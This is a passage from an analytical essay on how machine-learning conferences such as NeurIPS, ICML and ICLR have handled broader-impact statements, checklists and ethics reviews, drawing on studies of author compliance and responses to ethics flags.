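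The next year, the programme chairs stopped requiring a separate section and made any discussion of societal impact fit within the page limit, as Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2021) explained in *Introducing the NeurIPS 2021 Paper Checklist*. The chairs raised that limit from eight pages to nine and encouraged authors to give societal impact priority in the extra space, though authors could still use it for another experiment. The chairs also promised to tell reviewers to reward authors for being open about negative impacts, rather than punish them. NeurIPS gave reviewers in its evaluations and datasets track much the same advice in 2026. This advice makes it less risky to be frank, but the reward is weak because each reviewer decides how to apply it.

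In *Examining Responsibility and Deliberation in AI Impact Statements and Ethics Reviews*, Liu, Nanayakkara and colleagues (2022) searched the 2021 papers for phrases such as "broader impact" and "societal impact", and extracted the text from the first match to the next section heading. They found a discussion of societal impact in 768 papers (32.9%). About a fifth of these had one only in the appendix, so roughly 27% of all papers had one in the main text. The median main-text discussion was 113 words long, compared with 138 for the 2020 statements (Liu and colleagues give 136).

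The fall from 90% to 33% suggests that most authors in 2020 wrote a statement because they had to. However, the two figures are not directly comparable:

- In 2020 every statement had its own section, whereas the 2021 search relied on key phrases. Liu and colleagues read 12 of the 1,566 papers without a match and found no missed discussions. Twelve is a small sample, and the result is compatible with a miss rate of up to about 22%. At that rate, the true share would be just under half.
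- The search could also overcount. The checklist's own question mentioned "negative societal impacts", so a paper that printed its completed checklist could match unless the team filtered it out.
- The 2020 rule asked about good and bad effects, and the 2021 checklist asked only about bad ones. An author who could think only of benefits had less reason to write anything in 2021.

NeurIPS also made the discussion optional, moved it inside the page limit and changed the question at the same time, so there is no way to tell which change mattered most.

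Liu and colleagues then read a random sample of 231 of the discussions. Only 26 (11%) proposed a way to mitigate a harm, although the conference's ethics guidelines asked for this, and in five (2.2%) the researchers had carried one out. One of the five described the environmental harm of training large models and offered a more efficient algorithm to reduce it, but that algorithm seems to have already been part of the paper's technical contribution.

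Many authors described the problem as outside their control. In 33 discussions (14%) they wrote about malicious users. Others left it to practitioners to take "care", argued that their whole subfield had the same problems, or deferred the matter to future work. Liu and colleagues worry that writing this way could strengthen researchers' belief that they are not responsible for the effects of their work. If so, a requirement could do harm even when authors comply with it.

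#### What authors do after an ethics flag

The same study's findings on ethics reviews are more hopeful. Authors replied to 56 of the 96 public reviews and, in every applicable case, were open to at least some of the suggestions. But authors waiting for a decision have good reason to agree with reviewers.

In *Governing AI Research Through Peer Review*, Nishi, Laprevotte and colleagues (2026) looked at what authors did once that reason was gone. They studied the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), which publishes all submissions and reviews, including those of rejected papers. Between 2022 and 2026, reviewers flagged 2,498 submissions for ethics review, and 1,857 of these were rejected or withdrawn. The team searched for later versions, read each candidate pair to confirm that it was the same project, and kept 446. They then compared each concern with the relevant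 part of the new version.

| Change after the flag | Resubmissions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| No observable change | 217 | 49% |
| Mainly wording | 153 | 34% |
| Procedures, methods or both | 76 | 17% |

In the first two groups, 83% of the total, the authors either left the concern unaddressed or mainly changed how they discussed it. The other 17% made changes such as removing identifiers, adding safety evaluations or seeking approval from an institutional review board. Nishi and colleagues also read the full review histories of 25 cases and found that authors often made concessions while reviewers could still raise their scores, then dropped those concessions after rejection. Three authors agreed to interviews, and one compared peer review to a "coin flip".

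This study is about reviewers' flags, so it doesn't show whether writing an impact statement changes anyone's research. Its evidence about flags is also limited, because the 446 resubmissions are only 24% of the flagged papers that ICLR rejected or authors withdrew. They exclude accepted papers and any project that authors abandoned because of the flag. On the other hand, some of the 17% may have changed their methods for unrelated reasons.

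The 83% figure also counts a change of wording as a failure to change the research, which is sometimes unfair. In the NeurIPS reviews that Liu and colleagues read, two-thirds of ethics reviewers recommended adding material to the paper, such as documentation or a fuller discussion of risks, and only 6% recommended removing anything. A reviewer who complains that a paper doesn't mention a risk may only want the paper to mention it. The 49% who made no observable change are therefore the more worrying group.

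Both studies support the lesson that authors respond to incentives, since they engaged less when the pressure was weaker. Neither tests whether a reward would produce better statements. Nishi and colleagues propose extending the pressure instead, by having authors confidentially tell the next conference about earlier ethics flags and how they responded. They also recommend an ethics review before the full paper, while authors can still change how they collect data or design experiments.

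### Guidance

The second lesson is that authors did not know what NeurIPS wanted. Ashurst and colleagues found that some wrote only about benefits, some only about technical effects, and some about reproducibility. They suggest that authors may have confused the section with the impact statements in grant applications, which usually emphasise benefits. This is plausible, since the US National Science Foundation calls one of its two main criteria for awarding grants "broader impacts".

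But confusion can't fully explain why authors favoured benefits. The 2021 checklist question was only about negative impacts, yet 36% of the discussions in Liu and colleagues' sample also covered positive ones, and a few covered only positive ones. Clearer instructions don't remove researchers' interest in promoting their work.

Ashurst and colleagues also wanted conferences to separate the parts of responsible research, such as reproducibility, the protection of people in datasets, and future effects on society. The 2021 checklist did much of this by including separate questions on each. Beygelzimer and colleagues wrote that authors had asked for more guidance on responsible research and more flexibility in how to discuss it. They put the checklist in the paper template so that authors would see it while writing, and tested it with volunteers. Authors could answer "no" to a question without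 risking rejection for that alone.

The checklist is still mandatory in 2026, but authors must now answer whether their paper discusses both positive and negative societal impacts. The instructions are far more specific than those of 2020. Authors should consider harms from a technology that works as intended, from one that gives wrong results, and from misuse. The instructions also limit an author's responsibility. Someone who improves image generators can reasonably be expected to mention deepfakes, but the inventor of a general method for training neural networks need not mention that it could help people train deepfake models faster.

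Two papers from November 2026 show that better instructions do not guarantee an answer. Xu, Liu and Sutherland (2026) present a statistical method in *Bet Imaginatively, not Historically in Independent-Data Sequential Testing*. They answered "No" to the question, explaining that they had briefly discussed a benefit but no negative impacts. This may be reasonable for a general statistical method.

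The other case is harder to excuse. Li, Liang and Raj (2026), in *MLE Agents*, describe AI agents that modify a Meta search ranking system that handles over a billion requests a day. They also answered "No", but their explanation lists risks that the paper does not discuss in comparable detail, including unsafe changes to the model and unequal effects on users. The checklist made them name the risks, which has some value, but they could do so without changing the paper. Two papers are too few to show how common this is.

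The 2026 call for papers for the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) requires a statement in a separate section outside the page limit, much as NeurIPS did in 2020. But it supplies a text that authors may copy when the consequences are "well established" for the field. The text says that the work aims to advance machine learning and has many potential societal consequences, "none of which we feel must be specifically highlighted here".

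That stock text is 33 words long, about the same as the average opt-out at NeurIPS in 2020. A repeat of Ashurst and colleagues' study on ICML papers would probably have to count it as an opt-out, even though it satisfies ICML's rule. ICML does encourage authors to consider whether their work needs more discussion, and warns that an ethics reviewer will see the statement if someone flags the paper. In separate guidance, ICML encourages authors to propose mitigations where feasible, but does not require them to cover every speculative use of a general method.

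Ready-made text also makes it easier to comply without reading the rule. In their March 2026 preprint *Tool-Genesis*, Xia, Hu and colleagues (2026) left the template's instructions in place as their impact statement, including the sentence that says authors are required to write one. This is a single preprint, and they may have corrected it since, but a check for only the section heading would have passed it.

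| Conference | Separate section | Inside the page limit | Simplest way to decline |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS 2020 | Required | No | Write "not applicable" |
| NeurIPS 2021 | Optional | Yes | Answer "no" or "n/a" |
| NeurIPS 2026 | Optional | Yes | Answer "no" or "n/a" and explain why |
| ICML 2026 | Required | No | Copy the stock text |

### Flexibility or a separate section

NeurIPS (2026) does not require a "broader impacts" section, and its *Main Track Handbook* says that authors may discuss negative impacts anywhere in the paper. There is a good case for this flexibility because a section at the end is easy to write at the last minute, and a risk that comes from a particular dataset makes more sense next to the description of that dataset. Beygelzimer and colleagues hoped that a flexible format would encourage authors to think about responsible research earlier. Prunkl and colleagues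 note that the British funding body UK Research and Innovation similarly dropped a separate impact section from grant applications because it wanted applicants to build impact into the project itself.

Ashurst and colleagues accept that a separate section cuts the discussion off from the main work. But readers and reviewers can find such a section, researchers can compare it across thousands of papers, and authors don't have to give up technical content to make room for it. The 4,337-word GPT-3 statement would not have fitted into one extra page.

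The 2021 figures suggest that the separate section gets more authors to write something, but they don't show that it makes authors think earlier or better. The chairs' argument depends on when authors think about societal effects, which is hard to tell from a finished paper. A grant application or an early ethics review is probably a better place to influence a project than either format, because it comes before the work is done.

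A conference could also combine the two approaches by requiring a short section outside the page limit, using the detailed instructions from the current NeurIPS checklist, and letting authors refer to discussions elsewhere in the paper. This would address the loss of space and visibility while still letting authors discuss a risk alongside the method that creates it.

### Transparency and deliberation

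The third lesson is the least specific. Ashurst and colleagues saw the variety of statements as a sign that the field had not agreed on their purpose. They called for continued debate within the community, involving experts on society and people whom the technology affects. Prunkl and colleagues had made more concrete requests, asking organisers to explain how reviewers assess a statement and how it affects the decision, to publish data on how well the requirement works, and to discuss its future in public.

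Conferences have made the most progress on publication. ACL Rolling Review's *EMNLP 2025 to include Responsible NLP Checklists as Paper Appendices* (2025) announced that EMNLP and later conferences in the same family would publish authors' completed checklists with their papers. ACL Rolling Review had based the checklist largely on the NeurIPS 2021 version. Reviewers were already using it, and a misleading answer could lead to rejection without review. The organisers hoped that publication would show other researchers how authors had handled ethical questions, and might encourage authors to think more carefully.

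Publication could also make authors more guarded. Prunkl and colleagues warned that researchers and their employers may fear legal or political consequences if they draw attention to a risk. A public checklist exposes authors further to those consequences, though it also gives them more reason to be thorough. The announcement gives no data on which effect is stronger, but comparing answers from before and after the change could help settle the question.

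ICML has gone further by publishing the original submission of each paper accepted in 2026 alongside the final version, the reviews, and the discussion between reviewers and authors. This would fill one of the main gaps in the 2020 dataset, which has no first drafts or reviews. Rejected papers remain a problem because ICML publishes them only if the authors agree.

The public can still see only some ethics reviews, mostly those of accepted papers. In 2021, NeurIPS's ethics reviewers looked at about 265 papers, up from 13 the year before, but Liu and colleagues could read the reviews of only 50 because the other 215 papers had been rejected and their reviews were private.

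There is less sign of the wider debate that Ashurst and colleagues wanted. The 2021 chairs made a serious effort to listen to the field. They read the author survey, followed the discussion at the broader impacts workshop and consulted dozens of researchers, as well as experts in AI ethics. But Beygelzimer and colleagues do not mention consulting people outside research who might be affected by it, such as patients, workers or people under surveillance.
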